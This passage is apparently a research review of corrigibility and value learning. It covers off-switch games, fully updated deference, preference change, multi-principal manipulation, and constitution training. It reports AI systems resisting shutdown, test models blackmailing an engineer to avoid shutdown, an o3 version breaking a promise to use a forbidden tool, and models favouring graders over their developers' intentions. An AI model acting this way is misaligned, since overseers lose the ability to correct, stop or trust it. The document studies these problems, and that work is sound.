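If the designer instead hard-codes the robot to stop on command, the person can order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the robot does something else. A working robot yields a payoff of 1 and a faulty one yields 0, so the average payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

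Hard-coding can also fail, because if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route on which nobody can give the shutdown command, it will take that route. A large reward for shutting down would make even a working robot shut down, so it would never do anything useful. Carey also tries giving the robot exactly the reward it would have received by continuing, an idea like Armstrong's compensation for changing goals. The robot then has no strong preference either way, so a trivial gain, such as reusing the shutdown button's parts, is enough to make it avoid the button.

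The sign error is only an example, and Carey thinks a wrong prior or discount rate could cause similar trouble. People need an off switch mainly when everything else has failed, so he wants shutdown to depend on one small module that engineers can verify, rather than on the whole prior and reward function being right.

### When each side knows something different

A robot can have a good reason not to ask even if the human never makes a mistake and the robot's model is perfect. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the robot knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

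| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the user's best rule is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and accept on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. The overall average is 1. But with legacy code, she then refuses when the code would work and accepts when it would fail. The robot does better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 7/4.

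The robot could solve the problem by telling the user which code it has. She could then choose correctly every time, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, and the robot could always defer. Garber and colleagues proved that this works whenever the robot can pass on everything it has observed. It isn't guaranteed to work when communication is limited, and in some games the robot defers less often when it is allowed to send a short message or when the human is given more information.

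They also proved that if the robot has all the human's relevant information, it never needs to defer. This matters because people worry most about being able to shut down systems that know far more than they do. In these games, acting without asking is good for the human, but only because the robot's model is right.

### Asking more than once

Whether Rob should ask also depends on how much answering would burden Alice. If it would lower her utility by more than 8, Rob should book the first hotel without asking. With a range of −10 to 90, that threshold falls to 0.5. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up each mug or touches each cushion. Nobody would want such a robot, so a useful one has to act on its own judgement some of the time.

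Waiting for human approval can also put an agent at a disadvantage when other agents are present. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether agents that would each defer on their own will still defer in a group. If two rival systems each expect the other to act without permission, each may lose by waiting.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* finds that in a game with more than one round, even a robot with a perfectly rational user may refuse to switch off. Suppose the robot proposes an action and the user says "off". The robot learns that this action is bad, but there may be a good one that it hasn't proposed yet. It does better to do nothing for a round and then propose something else than to switch off.

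Giving the user a third answer, "wait", fixes this. A rational user who says "off" when she could have said "wait" must think that nothing the robot might propose is worth doing. But this again depends on the user judging correctly, and long plans are hard to judge. The post offers some reassurance that a robot that stays on in this way still doesn't carry out the action the user rejected.

### Learning first and acting alone

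Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, develops this into a general objection.

Suppose an AI has three candidate utility functions and has begun to maximize U₁. It sees its programmers walking towards the off switch and concludes that U₁ is wrong, which leaves U₂ and U₃ equally likely. If it shuts down, the programmers will pursue their own wishes and bring about an outcome v₂ if U₂ is correct, or v₃ if U₃ is. Let m be the best compromise that the AI could achieve under its present beliefs. It prefers shutting down to pursuing the compromise if

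½ · U₂(m) + ½ · U₃(m) < ½ · U₂(v₂) + ½ · U₃(v₃)

The programmers needn't be as capable as the AI for this to hold. They only have to do better at what they really want than the AI would do with a compromise. In the following example, the AI could score 100 if it knew the correct function, and the programmers would score 70:

| What the AI does | Score if U₂ is correct | Score if U₃ is correct | Expected score |
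|---|---|---|---|
| maximizes U₂ | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| pursues the compromise | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| shuts down | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| avoids shutdown, learns which function is correct, then maximizes it | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The AI would shut down if not for the case in the last row. The argument fails in that case, and an AI that can foresee it has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain.

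Arbital discusses making the AI believe that it could never find out which function is correct, but this would remove its reason to defer. The AI defers only because it expects people to act differently depending on which function is correct, which would let it learn by watching them. If it had no way to learn more, it would maximize a fixed blend of the two functions.

The example doesn't contradict the off-switch theorem. If U₂ or U₃ is correct, shutting the AI down loses the programmers 30 units of utility by their own standards, so perfectly rational programmers who knew what the AI would do next wouldn't press the switch. The AI has to assume they are mistaken or poorly informed, or that they objected only to U₁. Reasoning like this last assumption also keeps the robot on for another round after its first proposal fails.

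### Would the agent be right to resist?

Defenders of assistance games can reply that an AI whose candidate utility functions include the correct one helps people by staying on when they try to switch it off. Its refusal is harmful only if it is mistaken about what they want or how well it can provide it, and more capable agents should make fewer such mistakes. On this view, the problem of fully updated deference is just a combination of the familiar risk that the prior excludes the truth and the risk that competitive pressure will lead developers to build systems that act effectively but have poorly calibrated beliefs.

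However, greater capability doesn't correct every kind of mistake. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that is certain people want the universe full of paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. When people rush to switch it off, it can learn at most that it has chosen the wrong colour. It then finds out that their favourite is red and makes red paperclips, which is a complete success by its own standard.

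The same essay records an exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell objected that an AI could become certain of such a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better candidate a probability of zero. He argued that if the prior left out the true utility function but included one that differed from it by 0.1%, people would probably still do far better with the AI than without it. He also saw no problem with an AI that stays on just to keep observing, if this is guaranteed to be harmless, and said that without that guarantee the AI has a reason to ask permission.

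Yudkowsky answered that an AI will stop asking, even if it is still uncertain, once it expects further evidence to be worth less than the resources needed to get it. He thinks any learning rule we now know how to write would by then have settled on goals far from human values. Nobody would need to switch off an AI built with a perfect rule, but an AI whose designers had left out one line of code wouldn't let them add it.

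So the dispute depends on whether the learning procedure would reach the right answer with unlimited evidence, which is the question behind Christiano's imagined table of everything a person would do. Many researchers want a dependable off switch because they doubt that anyone can write a procedure that would, and an agent that is uncertain about the objective still needs such a procedure.

A more modest defence is that the limit may be far off. While an agent still has much to learn from people, its uncertainty gives it a reason to be careful and to ask, and researchers could use that time to improve its model of people. This would help with an agent that lacks evidence, but not with Carey's faulty robot, which ignores its instructions from the first move.

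### Is a shutdown request strong evidence?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts the arguments that dangerous agents would be hard to switch off. These include a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who shows that, under six assumptions about an agent's preferences and choices, the agent will reliably prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed.

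Thorstad replies that a request to shut down can change what the agent expects. An urgent human warning is evidence that continuing could be catastrophic, so an agent that takes the warning seriously may prefer to be shut down. He compares such an agent to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. To show that shutdown is difficult when it matters most, one would have to argue that agents will be badly confused about human wishes, or largely indifferent to them, even when people express those wishes emphatically. Thorstad thinks this is a much stronger claim than that agents won't always do what we want.

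Thorstad is right that the stronger claim needs its own defence. Carey's example shows that an error as simple as one wrong sign is enough to make a warning useless, but it doesn't show how likely such errors are. Tests of current language models can't settle this either, because these models are not value learners. In one such test, *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found that seven models failed to comply with between 0.8% and 3.6% of shutdown requests, depending on the type of task, and sometimes carried on after verifying that the request was genuine.

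Thornley prefers training the agent to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so that it wouldn't try to run for longer to achieve more. This approach doesn't rely on what the agent believes humans want. It would apply whatever the agent's objective was, so a sign error in the reward wouldn't by itself give the agent a reason to prolong its own operation.

Thorstad objects that training an agent to be neutral about the length of a game would make it perform worse. Cullen and colleagues trained such agents to collect coins in small grid games. In one of Thorstad's examples, a game has two coins and lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and has time to collect both coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins it could collect with the extra moves.

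## Whether people have one fixed objective to be learned

A machine can learn the right answer about what someone wants only if a right answer exists. The definition of an assistance game assumes that it does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the reward parameter θ as "static", and it belongs to a single human. But people can't always rank their options, they change their minds, and they often share a machine with others who want something else.

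### Values without a common measure

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a woman who can stay in a democratic country, where she risks severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She can't say that either option is better, and an extra $100 a year abroad would leave her just as torn. The paper calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because if staying and leaving had equal utility, the extra $100 would give leaving a higher utility than staying.

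The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often can't be measured on a common scale. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, concludes that if Berlin is right, no utility function can fully represent human values, and better data won't help because the values have no correct weights. He calls the assumption that people have utility functions "a normative commitment disguised as a modeling choice".

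A defender of value learning could answer that the woman has a ranking but hasn't worked it out yet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in real people, but it can be hard to tell a missing ranking from an undiscovered one. A machine should behave differently in the two cases. Suppose staying scores 10 for freedom and 2 for security, leaving scores 2 and 10, and any weight on freedom between 0.3 and 0.7 seems reasonable to her. A value learner that treats the weight as an unknown fact, equally likely to be anywhere in that range, gives both options an average of 6. If the extra $100 adds 0.01 to security, leaving rises to 6.005 and the machine recommends it. An agent that accepts every weight in the range as legitimate would recommend leaving only if it scored higher at all of them. At a weight of 0.7, staying is still ahead by 7.6 to 4.4, so this agent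 makes no recommendation.

The usual reply to Berlin's argument is that a utility function need only be a workable summary. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this for narrow tasks. People who buy groceries or plan a trip readily trade quality against cost or time against comfort, so a single score does little harm. A score is also compact, whereas a list of comparisons between all possible futures would be enormous and would give little guidance in a new situation. A single score works less well for an assistant that advises someone for years, because the assistant would steadily push the person towards one career or country over another when they had no preference between them.

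An agent that respects the gaps still has to act. Spizzirri says that it must use hidden weights, pick arbitrarily or ask a person, and that asking about every decision doesn't scale. This is a serious problem for a system that has to balance free expression against safety while moderating millions of posts. It is less serious for the woman's assistant, which can discard any option that is worse under every reasonable weighting and let her choose from the rest.

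There is also an old worry that others could exploit such an agent. Suppose it has the job abroad with the extra $100. It has no preference between staying and taking the job, with or without the extra $100, so it might swap the job for staying and then swap staying for the same job without the $100. Thornley points out that the agent can avoid this loss if it never accepts an option worse than one it has already turned down. Its choices then depend on its past options as well as its current ones.

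Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to treating preferences as the target because people construct them from reasons and values, which a ranking leaves out. This objection would apply even if every preference were complete. Someone may choose one film over another because it is funnier or because it is shorter, and a machine that records only the choice can't tell which film they would want on a free evening. They suggest modelling a choice in three stages. The person judges the options by each value separately, combines the judgements where possible, and then decides. A designer who followed this suggestion would have to write a richer model of the human, including the concepts people use to judge things.

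### Which self counts

Some changes of preference are consistent with a static θ. For example, a film subscriber who discovers a taste for westerns may have had it all along. Other changes come from drift, a deliberate decision or adaptation to circumstances, so the later preferences are not simply a better-informed version of the earlier ones. An assistance game can allow for some of these changes. The repeated game did so with a new preference in each round, but its guarantee required that the players' choices not affect the preferences.

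Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what happens when an AI system changes what people want. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob rates each step of being left alone at 10 and each step of conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing a theory makes him a believer, and he then rates being left alone at −100 and conspiracy theories at 100. If the system leaves him alone for a step, he returns to his original views.

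Over three steps, the totals depend on whose ratings the system adds up:

| Whose ratings count | Leave Bob alone | Always show him theories | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 | leaves him alone |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 | shows him theories |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 | shows him theories |

In the second row, Bob objects to the first theory but enjoys the next two enough to make up for it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on long-run engagement approximate this rule, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. A robot that assumed a static θ could make a related mistake by treating Bob's later enthusiasm as evidence of what he had always wanted.

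Always serving the earliest self can also go wrong, although the table may seem to favour it. If Bob had started as a believer, the system would keep him one, even if he later began to doubt. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. A system that serves the original Derek pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, unhappy at every step, whereas a system that adds up his ratings as he goes leaves him alone.

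No rule based only on the ratings can always match our intuitions. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer that can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but is glad of it once she is energized. Her ratings and the way they change are exactly the same as Bob's, yet many people would approve of the nudge and not of the conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues argue that reward learning could easily produce the same ratings for both cases, even if accurate ratings would differ.

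They compare eight rules and find that each either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be useful. One rule uses the preferences people would have had if the system had done nothing, much like the default policy Armstrong and colleagues used to protect a learning process. This rule protects Bob but still lets the system make Derek a poet. The most cautious rule allows a plan only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as inaction. It protects both men but also prevents the system from nudging Diana.

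Carroll and colleagues also prove that any rule of this kind is equivalent to a single fixed reward function over complete histories. Dewey's candidates are already functions of complete histories, so a value learner could include one candidate that favours Bob's original self and another that favours his present self. But it would need evidence to choose between them, and every answer Bob gives comes from one of those two selves, so the designer would have to decide in advance how much each answer counts.

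*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if we measure alignment only by whether people get what they say they want, we can't distinguish a system that respects their choices from one that has shaped their wishes to suit itself.

### Several people and one robot

In a multi-principal assistance game, one robot serves several people, each with a private reward function, and tries to maximize a combination of their rewards, such as the sum. Each person wants the robot to favour their own reward, so they can benefit from exaggerating their preferences. In the original assistance game, the human had no reason to mislead the robot because they shared a reward.

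Suppose Mia would like a room at 20 degrees and Leo at 24, and a robot sets the heating to the average of the temperatures they choose while it watches. If both are honest, the room is at 22. But Leo can choose 28, which brings the average to exactly 24. With N people, the best choice for each is

N × (own ideal) − (sum of the others' choices)

or as close to it as the dial allows. If Mia and Leo both do this and the dial runs from 15 to 30, she ends up at 15, he ends up at 30, and the room is at 22.5. If the dial started at 10, the room would be at 20, which is Mia's ideal. The range of the dial has affected the outcome, though it has nothing to do with what either of them wants.

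*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) derives a more general version of this formula for robots that apply the path model of Ziebart and colleagues to everyone's pooled demonstrations. A person can quickly compute the best misleading demonstration, so computational difficulty does not prevent manipulation. Changing how the robot combines the demonstrations does not prevent it in general either. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that if demonstrations serve only as messages and people's preferences can take any form, every deterministic method is open to manipulation unless it lets one person decide or allows only two outcomes.

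However, demonstrations usually affect the demonstrator's own reward as well as informing the robot. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) analyse a "bandit apprentice", a robot that people take turns operating before it acts for the whole group. (The name comes from the "multi-armed bandit", a standard problem about choosing repeatedly among options with different payoffs.) Whoever operates the robot receives the reward from the option they choose, so misleading the robot means choosing an option they like less.

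Take a man who values three options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Two other people vote for his second and third choices, and the robot picks at random if there is a tie. If he votes honestly, all three options tie, which is worth 0.33 to him on average. If he votes for his second choice, it wins and he gets 0.4. Now suppose that he votes by using the robot for one turn, and that he cares as much about this turn as about the robot's later action:

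| | Honest | Misleading |
|---|---|---|
| only the robot's action counts | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| his own turn counts too | 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.80 |

In this voting system, misleading the robot can benefit a person for a third of all possible valuations when voting requires no sacrifice, but for only a ninth when people vote by demonstrating.

With more turns, the cost of misleading the robot increases. If someone has T turns and is honest in a share γ of them, the dishonest turns lose at least (1 − γ) · T · Δ, where Δ is the gap between their favourite option and the next best. The most they can gain from the robot's single action is the value of the favourite, R\*. Misleading the robot this often can't pay if

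T > R\* / ((1 − γ) · Δ)

If the robot takes each person's most frequent choice as their vote, a liar has to make misleading choices at least half the time. For the man above, the limit is 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.1) = 10 turns, so with more than ten, his best strategy is to be honest, whatever the others do.

The result depends on the robot acting only once. If it repeated its choice 100 times, the man could gain 100 times as much by lying, and he would need more than 1,000 turns before honesty was sure to be best. People mostly want robots that do a lot of work after a little teaching, which is when lying is most tempting.

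Honest choices may also reveal too little. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would choose it. Fickinger and colleagues suggest rewarding each person only the first time they choose an option, so that the order of their choices reveals their ranking. The robot would still need a common scale to compare how much different people care.

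Developers who train language models on raters' comparisons have the same problem, but their raters give up nothing by misreporting a preference. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single strategic rater can ruin the result of an existing method by feigning a strong preference about something that nobody, including that rater, cares about. They also prove that, in the worst case, any method under which honesty is always a rater's best strategy can achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible total for k raters.

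Their partial remedy is to estimate each rater's reward function separately and take the median instead of the average. If three people want a room at 20, 22 and 24 degrees, the median is 22, and it stays 22 if the person who wants 24 asks for 30. The method makes honesty approximately optimal for raters and approaches the best policy as the number of raters and the amount of data increase, but only under extra assumptions, including that the system can adjust each relevant feature independently.

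### What people would want on reflection

An AI might deal with all three difficulties by pursuing people's idealized preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had "grown up farther together". The philosophers Roderick Firth and Richard Brandt had earlier appealed to an ideal observer who is informed, impartial and calm. Reflection might settle the woman's choice between two countries, give Bob one considered view of conspiracy theories, and bring people who disagree closer together.

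To build this idealization into an agent, the designer has to specify what people learn and in what order, what counts as being calm or impartial, and which changes of mind are improvements. Carroll and colleagues point out that calling energized Diana her "higher self" is already a value judgement. Someone also has to decide what the agent should do if reflection leads people to different conclusions, or if one person's conclusions would depend on the route their reflection took.

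Evidence is a further problem. Firth's ideal observer is omniscient and has never existed, so an agent would have to infer the observer's wishes from the behaviour of ordinary, confused people. The agent might also gain some influence over the imagined process, as in Demski's example of the ideal society. And if Berlin is right, more knowledge won't settle every choice, since the woman could know everything about both countries and still have no common measure for freedom and security.

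Even if an ideal is correct, a person may not come to share it. Carroll and colleagues note that an agent serving one privileged set of preferences may still lead the person away from them, as happened to Derek when the system served his ambition to be a poet.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that idealized preferences can help when people lack information, but they would have a general-purpose assistant aim to meet the standards of a good assistant instead. It would still learn what its user wants, but it would also leave hard choices to the user, allow the user's values to change without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this, since raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would personally enjoy it.

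This avoids deciding which of Bob's selves is the real one, but it requires a standard for what counts as manipulating him. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate such standards, and expect the standards to differ between AI systems. Developers could then train an assistant on people's judgements of whether it had met the standards, but they would again have to assume something about how those judgements relate to the standards.

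## Whether the link to human wishes can be learned instead of written by hand

In almost every design described so far, a person has to write down how people's choices depend on what they want. Machines now learn to recognize speech and faces from examples, without hand-written rules, so perhaps they could learn that relationship too.

The strongest reason to doubt that the link can be learned is that behaviour alone doesn't determine what a person wants, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved. Something besides the data is needed to select among the possible wishes that fit the behaviour. If the designer doesn't choose it deliberately, it will be an accident of the learning method, such as a network's initial weights.

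The strongest reply is that the designer may have to supply very little by hand. People often describe their own mistakes, writing that they regret a purchase, that they meant to leave earlier, or that they smoke and wish they didn't. If the designer assumes only that such statements are usually sincere, a machine could learn thousands of particular biases from them, including some that no psychologist has named.

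Both arguments can be right, because a designer may have to assume something about people without having to write a full likelihood. If so, the question is how much the designer must assume.

### Learning how people go wrong

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A machine that wrongly attributes this to impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

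To avoid assuming any particular bias, they modelled the planner, the part of a person that turns wishes into actions, as a neural network. The network takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. If the rewards are known, training adjusts the network until its moves match the person's. The same method can also hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards.

They still needed assumptions to get around the theorem. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, which they admit is a strong assumption. They also needed either some tasks in which the machine already knew what the person wanted, or the assumption that the person planned almost perfectly. In the second case, they trained the network to imitate a perfect planner before adjusting the network and the rewards together.

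The tests used twelve simulated people in small mazes. Some planned perfectly, and others were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or too cautious. Half of the twelve also made random errors. The score is the share of the available reward that an agent would earn by planning perfectly for the inferred reward function.

| How the machine models the person | Average score |
|---|---|
| assumes perfect planning | 67.0% |
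| assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| learns the planner, starting from a perfect one | about 86% |
| learns the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| learns the planner and rewards together from an untrained network | 2.6% |

The untrained network failed because, as the theorem suggests, it had no way to tell whether people seek the rewards or avoid them. When the simulated person was a perfect planner, the network learned almost nothing about what the person wanted, yet it predicted 72% of the moves in new mazes, compared with 64% for the network that had started from a perfect planner.

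Learning the planner also lowered scores, because the network could only approximate planning. Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planning program that assumed the person planned almost perfectly. When the person planned perfectly, this program scored 98%, against about 87% for the learned planners. It also beat the planner learned from known rewards on all five biased people who made no random errors, probably because a biased person who eventually reaches the best square still reveals where it is. But with two of the people who made random errors, its score fell to 9%.

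Shah and colleagues concluded that designers need a middle ground between learning everything and assuming a specific bias. They expected the disadvantage of learning to shrink as neural planners improved.

### A blueprint that the assistant cannot see

*AssistanceZero* tried a learned human model in a much larger assistance game and tested the result on real people. The game takes place in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. Only the human sees a transparent blueprint of a house. The pair gains one point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and loses one for each mistake. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, while earlier assistance games had fewer than twenty goals.

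No machine could list that many candidates and apply Bayes' rule to each. Instead, a neural network uses the history of play to estimate the probability of each type of block at each location. It also predicts the human's next action, and a search program uses both predictions to choose the assistant's actions. A standard reinforcement-learning method had to learn to guess the house and to act on its guesses at the same time. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing.

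The assistant needs a simulated human to practise with, and this is where the designer would normally write the link. The researchers compared eight simulated humans. Two pursued points, and one of these was close to Boltzmann-rational. Three imitated recordings of real players, and three were hybrids that used an imitator to suggest moves and a search for points to choose among them. The table gives results for the two that pursued points, the best imitator and the best hybrid:

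| Player | Error in predicting real players' moves | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| pursues points, roughly Boltzmann-rational | 12.2 | 99% |
| pursues points by searching ahead | 6.9 | 100% |
| imitates recorded players | 1.9 | 41% |
| hybrid | 2.0 | 75% |
| real people | – | 80% |

The imitators learned from 18 recordings of five people. They predicted moves well, but their small errors accumulated and they built too slowly. The hybrid predicted moves nearly as well and worked about as fast as a person.

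The researchers then trained an assistant with each simulated human and tested it with all eight. The assistants trained with the two point-seekers did worst, and those trained with hybrids generally did best. Six of the eight test partners were imitators or hybrids, which may have favoured assistants used to that style of play. But the point-seekers were also far worse at predicting real people, so a few hours of recordings seem to have given a better link here than the usual formula.

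Only the assistant trained with the best hybrid was tested with real people. Sixteen participants each built a house alone, with this assistant, with an assistant that imitated a human helper, and with an expert human helper. For helpfulness, they rated this assistant 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with this assistant than alone. In simulations, it built about a quarter of the house and reduced the simulated human's actions from 245 to 179.

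It could also learn from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Nobody had to write a likelihood for broken blocks, whereas the office assistant's designer would have had to write one for a pushed-away cup.

The researchers could learn the link from so few recordings because they had handed out the blueprints and so knew what each player wanted. Every recorded move came with the correct θ. Shah and colleagues gave their machine the same help by supplying known rewards. Outside the game, nobody can record a person choosing a career and look up the true reward function.

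The researchers also wrote the scoring rule by hand. If a player came to dislike the house halfway through, the assistant would still earn points for finishing it.

### Language models as the link

Language models have already learned from an enormous amount of writing about what people want and regret. If you describe a user pushing away a cup of tea, a current model will infer that the user probably doesn't want it.

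One modest use for this knowledge is to set the prior. Merker and colleagues do this by having a language model pick out the irrelevant features, but the designer still writes the rest of the link. The robot assumes that people's answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and that if it asks someone to concentrate on certain features, that person ignores all the others when answering. So if the language model wrongly labels a feature irrelevant, such questions can't correct the error, because under the robot's likelihood the answers carry no information about that feature.

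A language model could also play the human. *AssistanceZero* proposes this as future work for training chatbots. Designers would collect descriptions of tasks. One language model would act as a user with a given task, and a second would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant wouldn't see the description, so it would have a reason to ask questions. It would also gain little by fooling the simulated user, because the second model would know the task.

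This would replace a hand-written human policy with a language model's imitation of how people talk. But the task description again acts as a known θ, and the simulated users would have to make the same mistakes as real ones. If they explained themselves more clearly than real people do, the assistant could learn to rely on that clarity and misread real users, much as a pragmatic robot misreads a person who isn't trying to teach it.

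The most ambitious use of a language model is to have it interpret a goal written in plain English. The agent would describe each possible plan to the model, ask whether the plan is what the agent's user, Maya, wants, and choose the plan that gets the best answer. The model would also match words such as "healthy" to things in the world, a task Hibbard left to an unspecified algorithm.

The designer would still have to choose the question. Suppose it is five in the afternoon and Maya, who usually orders coffee, has been sleeping badly:

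| Question | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| What would Maya choose now? | coffee |
| What will she wish tomorrow that she had drunk? | herbal tea |
| What would she choose if she had read the research on caffeine and sleep? | decaffeinated coffee |
| What would suit everyone who shares the pot? | ordinary tea |

Even if a model answered all four questions correctly, the agent would still need to know which answer to act on. The questions differ in whose wishes count, at what time, and how much that person knows. The designer also has to decide whether to ask about Maya's wishes before the agent talks to her or afterwards, since the agent might change her mind. The model could help choose a question, but someone would have to word the request for help.

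A model that answers nearly every question correctly could still be dangerous to optimize against. Suppose it classifies 99.9% of plans correctly, and the agent considers 10,000 plans, of which ten are good. The model will label almost all the good plans and about ten bad ones as good, so an agent that picks at random from the plans labeled good has roughly an even chance of picking a bad one. An agent that picks the plan the model rates highest may do worse, because it may find the plans that the model misjudges most.

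A model may also be able to answer such questions without acting on the answers. In the design above, separate code would turn the model's answers into decisions. Developers of today's language models instead mostly train the model itself to behave well, then have to find out what it learned.

### Training on written principles

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes in detail the values and behaviour the company intends for its model Claude. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of getting a model to follow this document.

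Their main tests were fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its assigned goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved 22% of the time. Further training lowered this by very different amounts, depending on the data. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Additional training data | Misbehaviour in the tests |
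|---|---|
| none | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| about as much, with more discussion of ethical reasons | about 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same kind | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing their own dilemmas | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked best for the amount of data used, even though the advice resembled the tests least. The resulting model also did better on a separate, broader audit than the models trained on dilemmas similar to the tests.

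To produce the advice, Claude drafted a reply to each user, then compared the conversation with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply. Without the rewriting step, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. A language model therefore supplied part of the link to human wishes by turning general principles into judgements about particular cases. Anthropic still chose the principles and the kinds of cases.

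In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Other evidence is less encouraging. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a model did about equally well on realistic chat and agent tests whether it had trained on documents about aligned AI or misaligned AI. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, any of which might explain why their results differ. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

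Kutasov and colleagues found a related gap in their own models. After training on the constitution, a model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. They take this as a sign that the model didn't fully identify with the character in the documents. The gap was still there in Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in the blackmail tests or similar tests.

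### When the model sides with the grader

A model's training also includes reinforcement learning, in which a grader's scores may conflict with the written principles. In the promise-breaking experiment by Højmark and colleagues, a late version of o3 followed what it had learned about the grader over what it had learned about OpenAI's leadership. They also ran a larger experiment on choices with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code.

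They trained 36 copies of each of four versions of o3 on documents that described two parties with opposite preferences. The two were drawn from the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented European laws. Over 14 coding tests, later versions favored the grader's preferences more over those of each other party. The balance between the other parties changed little. This suggests that reinforcement learning had made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, not to everyone's wishes.

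The increase was clear in only two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two. Højmark and colleagues had checked their method on models they deliberately trained to please one party. It usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They attribute this more to that model's training than to the method. Even if the method does favour the grader, a constant bias wouldn't explain why the effect grew between versions of o3.

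One transcript, selected as an example, shows a late version of the model recalling that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasons that its work is usually graded on whether the tests pass, promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and uses it anyway. The model could state what its developers wanted but did something else.

These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so they are poor evidence of how a released model would behave. But Kutasov and colleagues don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards. They say developers also need to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.

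It is hard to check whether this has worked, because a model that accurately predicts what graders want will often behave just like one that follows its developers' intentions. Højmark and colleagues quote a model that decided to side with users because graders would reward it for doing so. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and his team is working on monitoring models' internal activity directly.

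The same difficulty arises when separate code queries a language model about what Maya wants. If the model has learned in training to give whatever answer a grader would prefer, the agent will act on the grader's preferences as if they were Maya's.
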